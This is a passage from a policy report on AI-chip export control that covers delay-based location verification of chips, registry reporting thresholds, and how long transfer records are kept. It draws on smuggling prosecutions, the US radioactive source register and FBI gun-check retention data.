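A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that has never been used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, so a different chip can't answer in its place. Replaying an old reply doesn't work either, because the number is new each time. The server also records the round-trip time.

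Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A reply after 2 milliseconds means at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. It may be much closer, since the chip needs time to compute its answer and the signal rarely takes a straight route. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

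The formula requires choosing a signal speed. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and a well-equipped cheat might use them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, points out that nobody can beat a limit based on this higher speed. But using it makes the circles 50% wider, and IAPS estimates that honest chips might then fail to prove their location more than half the time.

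The precision depends mainly on how close the nearest measurement device is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used a public network of measurement devices to time connections to machines with rented Nvidia chips. One device got a reply from a machine with a B200 in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometers of the device. Combining 168 devices placed it within 44 kilometers of the data center the provider named. For a machine with an older V100 chip, the nearest honest device was farther away, so the limit was 298 kilometers and the combined result was 270 kilometers. Both tests ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

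In another test, the researchers had only 30 reference points, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. The provider said the machine was in Sofia, but the timing alone couldn't rule out Reykjavik. These tests covered a few machines, and the researchers timed the host computer's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip. The results show what distances the method can resolve, but not how reliably it would work across millions of chips.

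A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because its holder can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, because the holder can add delay and ordinary connections are often slow. IAPS cites average round trips of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A chip that replies slowly may have been smuggled or may have a bad connection, so the sensible entry for it is "unconfirmed".

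Attackers can exploit this uncertainty. IAPS describes a 2010 study in which attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. The remedy is to stop counting replies as confirmation after a fixed time limit. An attacker could also take over the servers. In another study that IAPS cites, controlling a third of them moved the result by about 700 kilometers.

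Even a registry that records only each chip's region makes location spoofing harder, because officials know roughly where the chip should be. IAPS gives the example of a cheat in South Africa whose chips are registered in Canada. Adding enough delay to make both places possible would look very suspicious, so the cheat would have to falsify the timing to each server separately.

### Borders

Time limits have to be strictest where a forbidden country is close. According to IAPS, Gdansk, Poland, is about 100 kilometers from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A 79-kilometer radius around a server in Gdansk excludes Kaliningrad, but a 298-kilometer radius includes it. To rule out Kaliningrad, the server would have to require a reply in less than 1 millisecond, which a chip in a permitted location might miss if its connection were busy. If the nearest forbidden territory were 1,500 kilometers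 away, the server could allow 15 milliseconds.

IAPS therefore expects a few servers to be enough for each of several large areas, including North America, Australia and Western Europe, but expects East Asia and Eastern Europe to need many more. Huizenga's June text allows the Secretary to require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, so the rules could follow this pattern.

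Near a border, checking that a chip is in the right country can require a measurement accurate to tens of kilometers, even if the registry records only the country. The system can measure precisely, store "confirmed in Poland" and delete the timing data. But if officials later suspected that someone had tampered with a server, they couldn't recheck its old results.

### Nvidia's service and failure-only reporting

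Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as an optional service. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its location feature relies on the delay between a chip and Nvidia-run servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. The November 30 announcement made the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

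The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts or give a total to compare that number with. The signed replies work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on older chips such as the H100, although researchers have demonstrated a basic version on that chip. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It hasn't said whether the agency will receive any data outside those audits.

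If companies run the checks, officials don't need the results for every chip. The optional reporting duty in Huizenga's text covers only failed checks, including signs of tampering, and companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Under such a rule, the government would hold a list of only the failures, and a thief who copied it would learn nothing about most of the chips.

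The list becomes less useful the more often chips that haven't been diverted fail to confirm their location. Suppose 1 percent of these chips in the invented registry fail in a given quarter because they are in storage or have network trouble. That makes about 29,800 failures. If another 2,980 chips, or 0.1 percent, have been diverted, only one report in 11 concerns a diverted chip. Chips can't confirm their location until someone installs and connects them, so every shipment in transit or in a warehouse would add to the list unless the rule exempted it. But an exemption would also cover the stage at which smugglers often redirect chips.

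Another weakness of failure-only reporting is that officials can't tell whether an unreported chip passed its check or was never checked. Companies could fix this by also reporting totals, for example that 4,096 chips were due for a check, 4,090 passed and six failed, which don't need to include locations. The list of failures is short but still sensitive, because smugglers who obtained it would know which chips officials had reason to look for.

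### The dispute over location checks

Supporters argue that such checks would give officials information they now lack. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Feldgoise and his colleagues at Georgetown compared inspections with delay checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and he told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar. He still recommends inspections as a supplement because delay checks have "serious limitations". The servers aren't the main expense. IAPS expects 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, according to figures in Transformer.

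Supporters also say that the checks reveal little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says they locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and points out that operators already monitor every chip's temperature and power consumption, which can reveal much more about its work. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly says the bill would have companies report possible diversions without giving up proprietary information. That is a fair description of a rule that only requires companies to report failures, but the record clause would also let the Secretary list every exported chip's location.

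The industry's objections have been partly technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't comment on it. But the company's decision to make its own tool compulsory for many customers is better evidence than either statement, and it suggests that the basic technology works.

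Transformer reports a concern that foreign governments will distrust chips that Washington can track and will buy from Huawei instead. A registry that stores only coarse locations gives them less reason for distrust, but only if they believe that the measurements are coarse and that the United States deletes the rest of the data. No public evidence shows how many buyers would leave.

### The right country and the wrong customer

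Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a problem that more precise location data cannot solve. A chip in Singapore may be running cloud services for an American company or may belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location is the same in either case.

An exact address is no more useful than a region for detecting a forbidden customer who rents the chips over the internet. Officials instead need to know who the cloud company's customers are, which is a matter for the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access. Nvidia says it will apply those rules worldwide.

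An unauthorized sale inside Singapore changes who holds the chips, so officials can catch it by comparing the holder's name in the registry with the name on the invoices or the building's lease. If officials know the name and region, they can find the address with one demand. If they know only the address, they can confirm that the chips are there without learning that the wrong company has them.

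## Thresholds below which chips go unlisted

Recording a region instead of an address hides a site's exact location, but a thief still learns who holds the chips and how many. A reporting threshold leaves small holders out entirely, so neither thieves nor officials learn anything about them from the registry. This trade-off can be worthwhile because a small number of very large sites hold much of the world's AI computing power. A threshold works badly when one owner has many small holdings.

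### What a threshold can count

A designer can set a threshold for a chip, a cluster, an owner's total or a shipment. A per-chip threshold determines which chip models the registry covers, and US export controls already set one based on performance. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on security hardware that could prove how someone uses an AI chip, Aarne and Petrie (2025) treat the US threshold as evidence that such a definition can work. After regulators updated it in October 2023, smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the new definition covered the right chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably leave out gaming cards, although the best are not much weaker than data center chips, as long as governments make some effort to prevent stockpiling.

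A limit per cluster needs a rule about which chips belong together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts chips as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the chips work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore count as a cluster even if they aren't connected. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so a neighborhood of home computers doesn't count as a cluster.

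A threshold based on an owner's total counts the chips at all of a company's sites. A per-shipment threshold is easier to apply because the seller already has an invoice, but a buyer who places ten small orders never crosses it unless someone adds them up.

Thresholds are usually set in operations per second, which largely determines how long a training run takes. But a chip performs more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. An H100 performs about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a limit that doesn't name a format is ambiguous by a factor of two. US export rules avoid this by multiplying the speed by the number of bits to get total processing performance (TPP), which is about 15,800 for an H100 in either format.

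Thresholds can also be set in units of memory or electrical power. Memory limits how large a model a set of chips can hold. Outsiders can check power more easily, using utility records or satellite images, but a power threshold also covers facilities that have nothing to do with AI.

### Four limits compared

President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, set its threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. It didn't name a number format, so the threshold was about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits. In the invented registry of 1,000 sites, the 20 largest have 100,000 H100s each, which is just under the threshold at 16 bits and about twice the threshold at 8 bits.

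The order's limit was high enough for its time that companies would have had almost nothing to report at first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, performed 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and that the performance of leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the record in late 2023 would have been a little over half the order's limit.

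Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist wouldn't cross it by accident. They calculated that with 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach the size of training run that the treaty would monitor, but two years to reach the size that it would ban. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. They expect officials to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

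A data center register can set its threshold in electrical power instead, as the EU database does at 500 kilowatts. A threshold of 1 megawatt would correspond to about 700 H100s, because an H100 draws about 700 watts and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Newer sites can do more computing with the same power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment, or almost 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

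The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, but exempted small exports. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that orders of up to 1,700 chips needed no license and didn't count toward a country's cap, and that most orders were this small. The regulation was stricter than a limit per order. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, set a limit of 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per calendar year, equal to 1,700 H100s, on the combined shipments from all exporters to one ultimate parent company.

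The license exception excluded countries under a US arms embargo and companies with a parent or headquarters there. Its limit applied to each calendar year's deliveries, so a buyer elsewhere could have received 5,100 H100s over three years without a license. The government has since dropped the rule, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

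| Limit | What it counts | Size in H100s | Sites it would list in the invented registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second (2023 executive order) | One cluster | 50,500 or 101,000, depending on the number format | 20 or none |
| 16 H100-equivalents (draft treaty) | One cluster, or chips in one place | 16 | All 1,000 |
| 1 megawatt | One building or campus | About 700 | 200 |
| 26.9 million TPP a year (AI Diffusion Rule) | One parent company's yearly deliveries | 1,700 a year | Depends on purchases |

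### How few entries cover most of the chips

The registry can leave out most sites and still cover most chips. The table shows the effect of a per-site threshold in the invented registry.

| Limit per site (H100-equivalents) | Sites listed | Computing power listed | H100-equivalents unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 97.3% | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 67.1% | 980,000 |

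A threshold of 1,000 chips removes 80 percent of the registry's entries but only 2.7 percent of the computing power it covers. A thief interested only in the largest sites would lose almost nothing. But a foreign government can find those sites without the registry, whereas it would struggle to compile the names and addresses of 800 small ones. The threshold therefore protects the information that is hardest to get elsewhere, though officials lose that information too and would also struggle to replace it.

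Real ownership is at least as concentrated as this. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so owners other than these five had nearly six million.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The rest isn't necessarily in small sites, since Epoch AI is still adding large ones to its dataset. But five companies hold 71 percent, which suggests that a registry of owners could be much shorter than a registry of sites with the same coverage.

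There is little public data on small sites. Pilz and colleagues collected about 500 systems, which they estimate at 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and included only those with at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they opened. By March 2025 that cutoff was about 2,000 H100s, so a registry limit of 1,000 would fall in the range they left out. Scher and colleagues estimated that range by fitting a Pareto distribution, in which a small share of clusters has most of the chips, to this data. Their estimate is a reasonable guess, but a government choosing a limit should first check it against chip makers' sales records.

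Owners are also often different from users. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A short list of owners would therefore consist mainly of cloud companies. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China, so the concentration figures describe the lawful market and can't show whether smuggled chips are in large or small holdings.

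### Small holdings that add up

An owner of 100 small sites in the invented registry holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. With a limit of 1,000 per site, that owner doesn't have to register any of them, while the owner of a single medium site with 5,000 does. If the limit were raised to 10,000, one company could own all 180 medium sites, with 900,000 H100-equivalents between them, without registering.

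Unlisted holdings also make the subtraction that officials use to look for undeclared clusters less reliable. With a limit of 1,000, the unexplained remainder includes 80,000 chips that small holders are not required to declare. Officials could not detect a hidden cluster of 8,000 chips unless they could estimate the small holders' total to within a few thousand. With a limit of 10,000, they would have to estimate a total of 980,000, and a 1 percent error would exceed the size of the hidden cluster.

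A threshold also creates a problem for export enforcement. Small sites have 2.7 percent of the invented registry's computing power, but they could well account for a much larger share of chip diversion because smugglers often use shell companies.

Under a treaty, officials would also worry that developers could use scattered chips together. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training limits work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit stay harmless. Training across several sites weakens the first condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares using this to evade limits with financial structuring, in which people split transactions to stay under the size that banks must report. Rahman (2026) modeled the problem in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a well-funded developer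 could exceed the training limits in current and proposed rules using only clusters too small to require registration.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors facing a determined state might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. They also thought the executive order's threshold for data centers was probably too high. This concern is much weaker for export control, where a chip in the wrong country is a violation whatever it computes.

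### The cutoff in the radioactive source register

The United States already has a national register with a cutoff of this kind. The National Source Tracking System tracks radioactive sources, small sealed capsules that hospitals and industry use to treat cancer, sterilize instruments or inspect welds. In July 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy formed a working group on "dirty bombs", which would scatter radioactive material. The group recommended the tracking system in a May 2003 report, according to the NRC.

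The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive sources in five categories, and the American system lists only categories 1 and 2. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that the ranking is based on the injury a source can cause. A category 1 source would probably kill or permanently injure someone who stayed in contact with it for more than a few minutes. A category 2 source poses the same danger after hours or days. A category 3 source takes days to weeks to cause permanent injury and is unlikely to kill. About 11,000 transfers a year involve category 1 and 2 sources, and the sender must confirm each time that the recipient has permission to take the source.

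The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticized the cutoff for two decades. In 2005, while the NRC was still developing the system, GAO reported that nearly all the sites where the Department of Energy had recovered unwanted sources held items that were individually too weak for the NRC to track but together dangerous enough to justify collecting. In 2022, GAO investigators succeeded in ordering category 3 sources as a test, but never took delivery. The NRC acknowledged that its tracking system would not have revealed the orders.

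The two agencies disagree partly about what makes a source dangerous. The NRC counts certain deaths and health effects, while GAO also counts the cost of evacuating and cleaning up an area. Allison Bawden of GAO, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), said those wider consequences "differ very little" between the tracked categories and category 3. The NRC answers that all radioactive material is already subject to security rules and that the chance of harm is low. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) asked Congress to consider requiring the NRC to track category 3 sources centrally, after the commissioners voted against a draft rule that addressed some of GAO's recommendations. Congress had not acted by February 2025.

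A chip registry could produce the same dispute. A threshold that suits the monitoring of giant training runs may look arbitrary to an export official looking for 300 smuggled chips. The analogy is weaker in another way, because the radioactive source system applies its threshold to each item, while a per-cluster threshold adds up the chips in one place. According to NRC's summary, GAO recommended a similar approach for sources in 2019, with extra security wherever weaker sources at one facility together reached the quantity of a higher category. Even that rule would not have covered an owner who kept a few items at each of 100 addresses.

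### Ways to cover small holders

The most direct remedy is to apply the limit to an owner's total. The owner of 100 small sites then has to register, but the entry can be a single national figure without addresses, so a thief would learn only the owner's name and total. The AI Diffusion Rule is a model for such a limit because it counted everything under the ultimate parent company. Exporters couldn't see what their competitors had sold to the same buyer, so each buyer had to certify that it hadn't already received its yearly allowance. Exporters then sent the certificates to BIS, which could have added up the shipments itself.

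An owner total depends on accurate information about who owns whom. Epoch AI notes that some data centers belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, so a registry needs a rule about who reports the chips. Dishonest owners can also hide their totals by setting up a new company for each site. An owner total doesn't help with customers who rent a little from each of several cloud companies, because they don't own the chips. Officials would have to find them through the cloud companies' customer records.

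Another remedy is to add a limit on memory. In Scher and colleagues' draft, chips count as a cluster above either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so a holder could keep 16 H200s under the speed limit but only nine under the memory limit. The registry needs no extra field, since officials can look up a chip's memory from its model. *The Closing Window* also suggests a maximum memory for unmonitored clusters. If that proved insufficient, governments could lower the size limit, which the paper says would make tracking harder and more intrusive. However, a memory limit would bring many ordinary businesses into the registry, because running finished models also takes a lot of memory.

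Small holders could also file a short entry. BIS required something similar for small exports, even though they needed no license. The exporter had to send a copy of the buyer's certificate within 30 days and give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. In the invented registry, the 200 larger sites could file all four fields and keep 12 quarterly versions, while the 800 small ones gave only a name and the current number of chips. By the rough exposure score used earlier, the file would score 11,200 points, compared with 48,000 for full entries from everyone and 9,600 with the small sites left out. The short entries would add 1,600 points of exposure but let officials close the gap of 80,000 chips in their subtraction. A thief would also get the names of the 800 small sites, some of which could not be learned from satellite images.

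Aarne and Petrie favor a low registration threshold for data center chips. They argue that the registry would cost little to manage, since a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the great majority of the chips and already keep records for export control. With a low threshold, officials would know whom to contact if evidence later showed that small holdings were more dangerous than expected. They can't easily reconstruct a list of small holders after the chips have changed hands.

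But concentration makes only the first part of the list easy to compile. In the invented registry, 200 entries cover 97.3 percent of the computing power, and officials need another 800 for the rest. Scher and colleagues would have countries register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the smallest. Aarne and Petrie's argument also considers the cost of administration but not the harm from a theft of the registry, which grows with every small holder whom outsiders couldn't otherwise identify. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend if the additional entries are short.

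### How a fixed limit ages

A limit that exempts small holders today may not exempt them for long, because newer chips are more powerful. Two eight-chip H100 servers exactly meet Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents. One server with eight B200 chips, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, exceeds it with about 18. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 chips of the same Blackwell generation, or more than 160 H100-equivalents at that rate, which is about ten times the limit. Seven such racks would exceed a limit of 1,000.

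Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold for AI chips in general. At those rates, a performance limit equal to 1,000 chips today would equal only 95 to 200 chips in five years. More holders would cross it each year, so the registry would grow even if no one decided to expand it. A power limit would instead become looser over time. Computing per watt in leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year, so a site could stay under 1 megawatt and have more than four times the computing power after five years.

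Better software creates pressure to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, they would have to cut the limit from 16 to less than two after two years, and if the trend continued, the limit would eventually reach consumer computers. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances also help whoever has the most chips, so officials can concentrate on the largest holders. Officials can let the limit rise if they want the registry to show who could build the most capable models, but they have to keep lowering it if they want to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability.

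A limit could rise automatically if the law defined it as a share of the largest site. One percent of Colossus 2 is about 11,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site doubles every seven months. At that pace, a 1 percent limit would pass 100,000 H100-equivalents within two years, and none of the sites in the invented registry would have to register.

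For export enforcement, a limit on the number of controlled chips avoids most of these shifts, because a smuggled B200 counts the same as a smuggled H100. Holdings just under the limit would still become more powerful with each generation, so someone would have to review the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the cluster limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

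When a registry raises its reporting threshold, some holders no longer have to report, but a thief can still copy their old entries until officials delete them.

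## How long registry records are kept

The retention period is how long the registry keeps a record before deleting it. It limits how far back both thieves and prosecutors can read, and prosecutors may not learn of a diversion until a year or two after it happened.

### The current entry and the log

A register of current holders has one entry per chip, which officials overwrite whenever the chip changes hands. In a log of past transfers, they add a line for each sale and keep the old ones. They use the register to see who has a chip today and the log to trace its earlier holders.

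A retention limit can apply only to the log, because the current entry has to last as long as the chip. If officials deleted every entry two years after the holder filed it, a chip that ran in one building for three years would drop out of the registry while still in use, and its honest holder would appear to have an undeclared cluster.

Suppose police abroad find a smuggled H100 and read its serial number. The log shows that the maker sold it to a distributor in Taiwan in January, the distributor sold it to a reseller in Malaysia in March, and the reseller sold it to a company in Thailand in June. Officials ask each seller for its delivery papers and each buyer to confirm receipt. The distributor and the reseller can do this, but the Thai company has closed its office. The reseller is therefore the last holder that can support its account, and may be the last honest one. It can tell officials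 who signed for the Thai company and how the company paid. If officials had only the current register, they would have the Thai company's name but would not know who had supplied it.

The log adds less if the dishonest party never reported its sale, because the current entry still names that party. The log is useful when front companies are involved. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that four people sent chips to China with the help of a firm called Janford Realtor, which never did real estate business, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*.

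Officials can delete transfer records on a fixed date, at the end of a rolling window, or when the holder scraps the chip. With a fixed date, they might delete all records of 2026 transfers on January 1, 2030. An auditor can easily check that, but the record of a January transfer would last about four years and that of a December transfer only about three, so a smuggler could delay a sale until December. A rolling window keeps every record for the same length of time, but if a smuggling scheme outlasts the window, officials delete the records of early shipments while the smugglers are still sending later ones.

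Deleting a chip's record when the chip is scrapped keeps the most history, but it depends on the holder's honesty. Someone who has sold 500 chips to a forbidden buyer could report them as scrapped, and officials would then delete the evidence. To prevent this, officials would need to require proof that the chips were destroyed, or wait a few years after each report before deleting the records.

### What a thief learns from the log

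A thief can learn who holds what from the current register, and who supplied each holder from the log. A foreign government that wants to buy through third countries would find the log useful for identifying resellers that have delivered thousands of chips without trouble, which it could then approach or imitate in paperwork. Delivery dates show how fast each holder is building. If a company took 1,000 chips a quarter last year and takes 3,000 a quarter now, a thief can make a fair guess at its plans for next year. Old entries also name former holders, and a company that has sold all its chips may have run short of money without telling anyone.

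Twelve full quarterly copies of the invented registry scored 48,000 points on the rough exposure score. Most entries don't change in a quarter, so a log of transfers stores the same history with less data. Suppose each of the 1,000 sites takes one delivery a year, and each log line has four fields (supplier, buyer, date and serial numbers). The current register scores 4,000 points, and each year of the log adds another 4,000. The score overstates the value of the oldest lines, because suppliers close and building plans change.

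### When violations come to light

How much log an investigator needs depends on how late violations surface. Assume that the average delay between an illegal transfer and its discovery is 18 months, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. In that distribution, the chance of discovery in any month is the same however long the violation has already stayed hidden. If officials delete each line after *T* months, the share of discovered violations for which the line still exists is

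1 − e^(−*T*/18)

This is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28 percent, for six months and 96 percent for five years. The table also gives the exposure score and the results for an average delay of 30 months.

| Log kept | Covered if the average delay is 18 months | Covered if it is 30 months | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4,000 |
| 6 months | 28% | 18% | 6,000 |
| 1 year | 49% | 33% | 8,000 |
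| 2 years | 74% | 55% | 12,000 |
| 3 years | 86% | 70% | 16,000 |
| 5 years | 96% | 86% | 24,000 |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 98% | 44,000 |

Each additional year of retention adds the same amount of exposure but covers fewer additional cases. With an 18-month average, the first year of logs covers 49 percent of cases and adds 4,000 points of exposure. Extending retention from five years to ten covers less than another 4 percent of cases and adds 20,000 points. With a 30-month average, the same extension covers almost another 12 percent of cases, which some prosecutors would want.

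The exponential shape is doubtful. If inspectors counted the chips at every site once a year, they would discover missing chips after six months on average and never after more than twelve, so a one-year log would be enough for anything they could catch. But annual counts won't be how officials find most diversions soon. Rehman points out that the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require any security mechanism, and that mechanism need not be an audit. Until then, officials depend on tips and seizures, which may come very late.

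Four American prosecutions from 2025 and 2026 give a rough check on the 18 months. investingLive (2025) reports that a California company, ALX Solutions, allegedly exported chips illegally from October 2022 to July 2025. In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty, and the Justice Department dates the exports to between October 2024 and May 2025. In the Florida case, the first two shipments, about 400 older A100 chips, went out between October 2024 and January 2025, and the alleged conspiracy lasted until November 2025. In Georgia, according to The Daily Signal, three people allegedly began in May 2023 to arrange an order for 750 servers in the names of Thai companies, and the purchase had collapsed by February 2024. California Insider dates the Georgia charges to March 2026.

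| Case | Dealings | Charges, arrests or plea | Age of the oldest dealing by then | What a six-month log would still have held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 months | February to July 2025 |
| Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | October 2025 | 12 months | April and May 2025 |
| Florida | Shipments from October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months | Neither of the first two shipments |
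| Georgia | May 2023 to February 2024, no delivery | March 2026 | 34 months | Nothing |

In the three cases with deliveries, the oldest shipment was about 20 months old on average, close to the assumed 18. A three-year log would have reached back to the start of all four schemes, though with only two months to spare in California and Georgia.

Four cases are a very small sample, and it is biased in both directions. The figures overstate discovery delays because prosecutors bring charges some time after they learn of a violation. In the Georgia case, the seller questioned the order on January 26, 2024, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, and about 26 of the 34 months came after that date. The Daily Signal writes that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off investigators. But the United States began restricting these chips only in October 2022, so it is too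 early to know how many violations take five years to surface.

The average also leaves out cases without charges. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company it suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no charges as of December 1, 2026. Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance." The company may never face charges, but officials want to know where its chips went. Tatlow (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* that Megaspeed obtained billions of dollars' worth of chips and reportedly passed them on to data centers and other destinations in undetermined locations.

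Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on November 23. Megaspeed now needs a license to buy advanced American chips, but the blacklist doesn't help anyone find the chips the company already bought. Officials would need the transfer history to find them, and some of that history is more than two years old.

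### The gun purchase records

The best evidence on the drawbacks of deleting records early comes from American gun sales. Licensed dealers must have the FBI check each buyer, and from July 2001 the FBI could keep the record of an approved sale for up to 90 days. The Justice Department proposed destroying these records within a day to protect the privacy of lawful buyers.

GAO's *Gun Control* (2002) tests the proposed one-day rule against the first six months of the 90-day rule, from July 3, 2001, to January 2, 2002. In that period, the FBI used stored records to start retrieving guns in 235 cases where it had approved a sale and then learned that the buyer could not legally have a gun. In 228 of these cases, or 97 percent, the FBI learned this only after the one-day rule would have destroyed the record.

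The average delay was 34 days, but that figure is too low because the FBI purged its records at day 80 and couldn't see any later cases. The number of cases had hardly fallen by then, with 52 between days 21 and 40, 50 in the next 20 days and 43 in the 20 days after that. If the delays were exponential, an average of 34 days among the cases visible by day 80 would imply a true average of about 88 days, and about 40 percent of the mistaken approvals would have come to light after the purge. This is a rough calculation from one small table, but it shows how deleting records can make it harder to see the harm done by deleting them.

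The 97 percent covers only part of the FBI's work. Most attempts to recover guns involved sales that went ahead because the FBI hadn't finished the check within three business days, and the proposal let the FBI keep those records for 90 days.

As a compromise, the Justice Department offered to keep the dealer's identification number for 90 days and destroy the buyer's details. GAO answered that this would still have lost about half of the 228 cases, because the FBI had found those through the buyer's name. In one of them, a man's purchase went through in September 2001 because a database didn't yet show a court protection order against him. When the man tried to buy another gun in October, an examiner found the order, and the stored record led back to the first sale.

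Officials who learn that a chip reseller is a front will want to find its other purchases, and for that they need records of buyers' names. Serial numbers and sellers' names only let them trace chips they have already found. Axios (2025) reported that the government seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the investigation around the Texas case. Officials can trace those chips by serial number, but many smuggled chips are never found.

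Early deletion also requires more staff. The FBI planned to check its examiners' decisions hourly or daily instead of monthly or quarterly, and to add ten people to the nine who did those audits. Congress nevertheless required the FBI, in a 2004 appropriations act, to destroy records of approved purchases within 24 hours, which makes prohibited buyers harder to identify, according to GAO's follow-up to another *Gun Control* report.

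### Telephone data

European figures seem at first to support keeping logs for only a short time. After the Madrid and London bombings, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required telecommunications companies to keep traffic and location data, but not the content of calls or messages, for between six months and two years (EUbusiness, 2014). In 2011 the European Commission published figures from nine countries on how old the data were when police and other authorities requested them in 2008.

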